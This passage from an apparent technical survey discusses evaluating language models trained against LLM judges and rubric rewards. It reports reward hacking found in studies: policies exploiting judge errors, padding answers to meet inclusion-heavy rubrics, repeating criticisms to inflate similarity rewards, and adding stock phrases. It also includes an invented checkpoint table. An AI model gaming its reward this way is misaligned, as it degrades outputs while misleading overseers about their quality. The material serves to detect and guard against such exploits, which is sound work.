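independent judges. Nine models from seven families labelled whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That makes them worth 2.18 judges. At the same correlation, a panel of three is worth 1.7. When all nine gave the same label, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Many of the sentence pairs were contentious even among people, but a test on ordinary preference pairs gave a similar figure of 2.0.

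*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The paper recommends calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers. Even high scores from several held-out judges aren't enough to show that outputs are good. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, some policies trained against one judge produced bad outputs that also scored highly with judges from other families. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs.

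### Exploited judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways in which a reward based on a *rubric* (the list of criteria for a question) can fail. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

They trained with one judge at a time, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the evaluation panel. Every 25 steps, they calculated

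$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge has credited it since the last check, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one, much as it had in medicine.

HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, supports the panel's results. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

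The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size, with nearly the same proportions for both judges. In the first, the criterion asked for several things and the answer had only some of them. In the second, the criterion asked for a statement that the answer only implied. In the third, the answer was merely on roughly the right topic. A judge of rewrites could easily make the first kind of mistake, for example by crediting "keeps the claim and both reasons" when only one reason survives.

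The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using the average of the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this test the panel was no more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the "exploitation" under the strong judge may be the panel's own error. The experts had rated answers from older models, which limits the comparison.

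To test whether the rubrics were incomplete, the researchers asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The panel rated the trained model higher for completeness (by 1.07 on a seven-point scale) but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

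The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew 2.8 times. This evidence is correlational, and the judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the preference for the starting model, because judges were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors.

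HealthBench was independent of the training but didn't reveal this loss, because its rubrics also give points mostly for what an answer includes. An evaluation can therefore use new questions, new criteria and a new judge and still miss the same problems as the reward.

### Repetition in stories and critiques

Simple counts can catch faults that judges overlook. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. One method scored each story against a complete, fixed rubric. In their own method, the starting model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and they added a new criterion to the reward every 100 steps. Training with the fixed rubric raised the score on a measure of repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58, while their own method lowered it to 7.52.

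The model trained on the fixed rubric also put stray non-English tokens into some stories. GPT-5.2, which hadn't supplied the reward, still preferred its stories to those of the starting model 57.5% of the time. The stories may have improved in other ways, but a win rate alone would not have revealed either fault. Three professional annotators preferred stories from the model trained with the new method to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time.

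Motwani and colleagues also trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. The win rate on that criterion rose throughout 200 steps, while the win rate for the whole story peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers and write a critique explaining the choice. Part of the reward was the similarity between the model's critique and a human one. When they measured similarity by recall, the model wrote far too many criticisms, since each extra one might match something in the human text. They switched to F1, but late in training the model began repeating the same criticisms, and its similarity reward rose while its choices got worse. They then told the language model measuring similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

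In a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, the most accurate measure was a version of recall, at 94%. The closest version of F1 reached 92%, a difference of one critique.

These studies cover open-ended writing and critique, so their figures don't transfer directly to rewriting, but the flaw in the similarity reward does. If a rewrite makes each point twice, BERTScore recall against the source is unlikely to fall. Precision may not fall either, because under greedy matching both versions of a point can match the same words in the source. But padding is easier to detect in a rewrite than in a story, because the source shows roughly how long the text should be and what it should contain.

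### An evaluation for a rewriting model

Recent translation studies check their results with several kinds of evidence. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi only to select translations and evaluates them with five other metrics, adding human ratings for English to Japanese. *PEGRL* uses XCOMET, which was not part of its reward, and two language-model judges, but notes that this doesn't fully rule out metric-specific effects.

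For a model that rewrites hostile posts, the evaluation could look like this.

| Measure | How to take it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric | Use a different base model and, if possible, different training ratings from the reward's | Gains that come from the reward metric's own errors |
| Human rating of meaning | Show raters the source and the rewrite | Lost reasons, added claims, a reversed stance |
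| Human rating of the target property | Show raters only the rewrite | Text that the classifier accepts but readers find rude |
| Copy rate | Count rewrites that differ from the source by less than, say, 5% | Posts left unchanged apart from a comma |
| Length ratio | Divide the rewrite's length by the source's, and look at the extremes as well as the median | Missing content or padding |
| Repetition | Find the share of three-word sequences that have already occurred in the same rewrite | Looping text |
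| Output diversity | Find the share of rewrites that contain the most common phrase absent from their sources | A stock apology or disclaimer |
| Reading | Read the highest-scoring rewrites | Faults that nobody has thought to measure |

The counts are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the designer should also collect them for the starting model and, where possible, for human rewrites. A copy rate of 10% may be right if a tenth of the posts were already acceptable.

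Diversity across rewrites needs a separate measure because measuring repetition within each rewrite won't detect a disclaimer that appears once in every one. The entropy of whole outputs, which revealed the hotel review, wouldn't detect it either if the rest of each rewrite were different.

Separate human ratings for preference and preservation of meaning matter because readers of rewritten arguments often preferred versions that kept less of the meaning. A single question about which version is better would hide that loss. Raters also shouldn't see several versions of the same post. Pan and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator at most one version from any series of edits.

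Reading the highest-scoring rewrites finds exploits much faster than reading at random. If 1% of 5,000 rewrites contain an exploit that outscores everything else, the top 50 will all contain one, whereas a random 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. It also helps to read the rewrites on which the reward and the held-out metric disagree most. Some of this reading could be automated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs that had exploited it, though this result doesn't show how often the agent would flag a sound run.

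### Choosing where to stop

A single evaluation at the end can't show whether an earlier version was better. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies began to exploit six of the eight flaws planted in a judge after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets out a schedule in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade new answers every 20 steps. A widening gap between their scores gives an early warning, although the paper stresses that the stronger judge can be wrong too.

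The table below shows five invented checkpoints of a model that rewrites hostile posts. People rated meaning and politeness from 1 to 5. The last column is the share of rewrites that contain the most common added phrase.

| Step | Reward | Held-out metric | Meaning | Politeness | Copy rate | Length ratio | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 22% | 1.00 | 2% |
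| 200 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 9% | 1.02 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 600 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3% | 1.21 | 19% |
| 800 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3% | 1.48 | 46% |

Step 400 is the best choice, although the reward is highest at step 800 and the held-out metric is highest at step 600. Between steps 400 and 600, the politeness rating stayed the same and the meaning rating fell by 0.4, while the rewrites grew longer and a stock phrase became more common. If the change in a post's rating has a standard deviation of 1, the average change over 200 posts is accurate to within about 0.14. The fall in meaning is therefore too large to be chance, but the difference of 0.1 between steps 200 and 400 could be.

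A designer who can't afford to have people rate every checkpoint could use the cheap measures to narrow the choice to steps 400 and 600, and have people rate only those two. It is safer to set the rule for choosing a checkpoint beforehand, such as taking the most polite one with a meaning score of at least 3.8, because it's tempting to adjust the rule later to suit a favourite.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the model's prompt, sample answers $o$ to each question $x$, and measure how much less likely the model finds those answers without the rubric:

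$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. It tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). For medical models of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping at its peak gave up at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. It may be less useful for rewriting, where the prompt usually states the criteria already and leaves a smaller gap to measure.

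### How a held-out metric wears out

When a designer uses the held-out metric to choose between models, the choice favours models that the metric overrates as well as models that are better. This is best-of-n selection applied to checkpoints instead of rewrites. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good and the metric's average score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest-scoring of five checkpoints will look about 0.012 better than it is. After 20 runs with different weights and penalties, each producing five checkpoints, the highest-scoring of the 100 will look about 0.025 better than it is. In the table, step 600 beat step 400 on the held-out metric by only 0.01, which is smaller than both of these overestimates.

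When a designer uses a metric to choose between models, the chosen model's score can overstate its quality, even if the metric was never part of the reward. Part of this error comes from the particular posts in the test set, and scoring the model on new posts removes that part. New posts don't help if the metric consistently overrates something, such as a humble tone. Twenty rounds of choosing weights, penalties and rules by that metric can steer the model towards a humble tone. The final evaluation therefore needs posts and a metric that played no part in any earlier choice, along with new human ratings. If the designer changes the model after a disappointing result, the next final evaluation needs new posts, new ratings and another unused metric.
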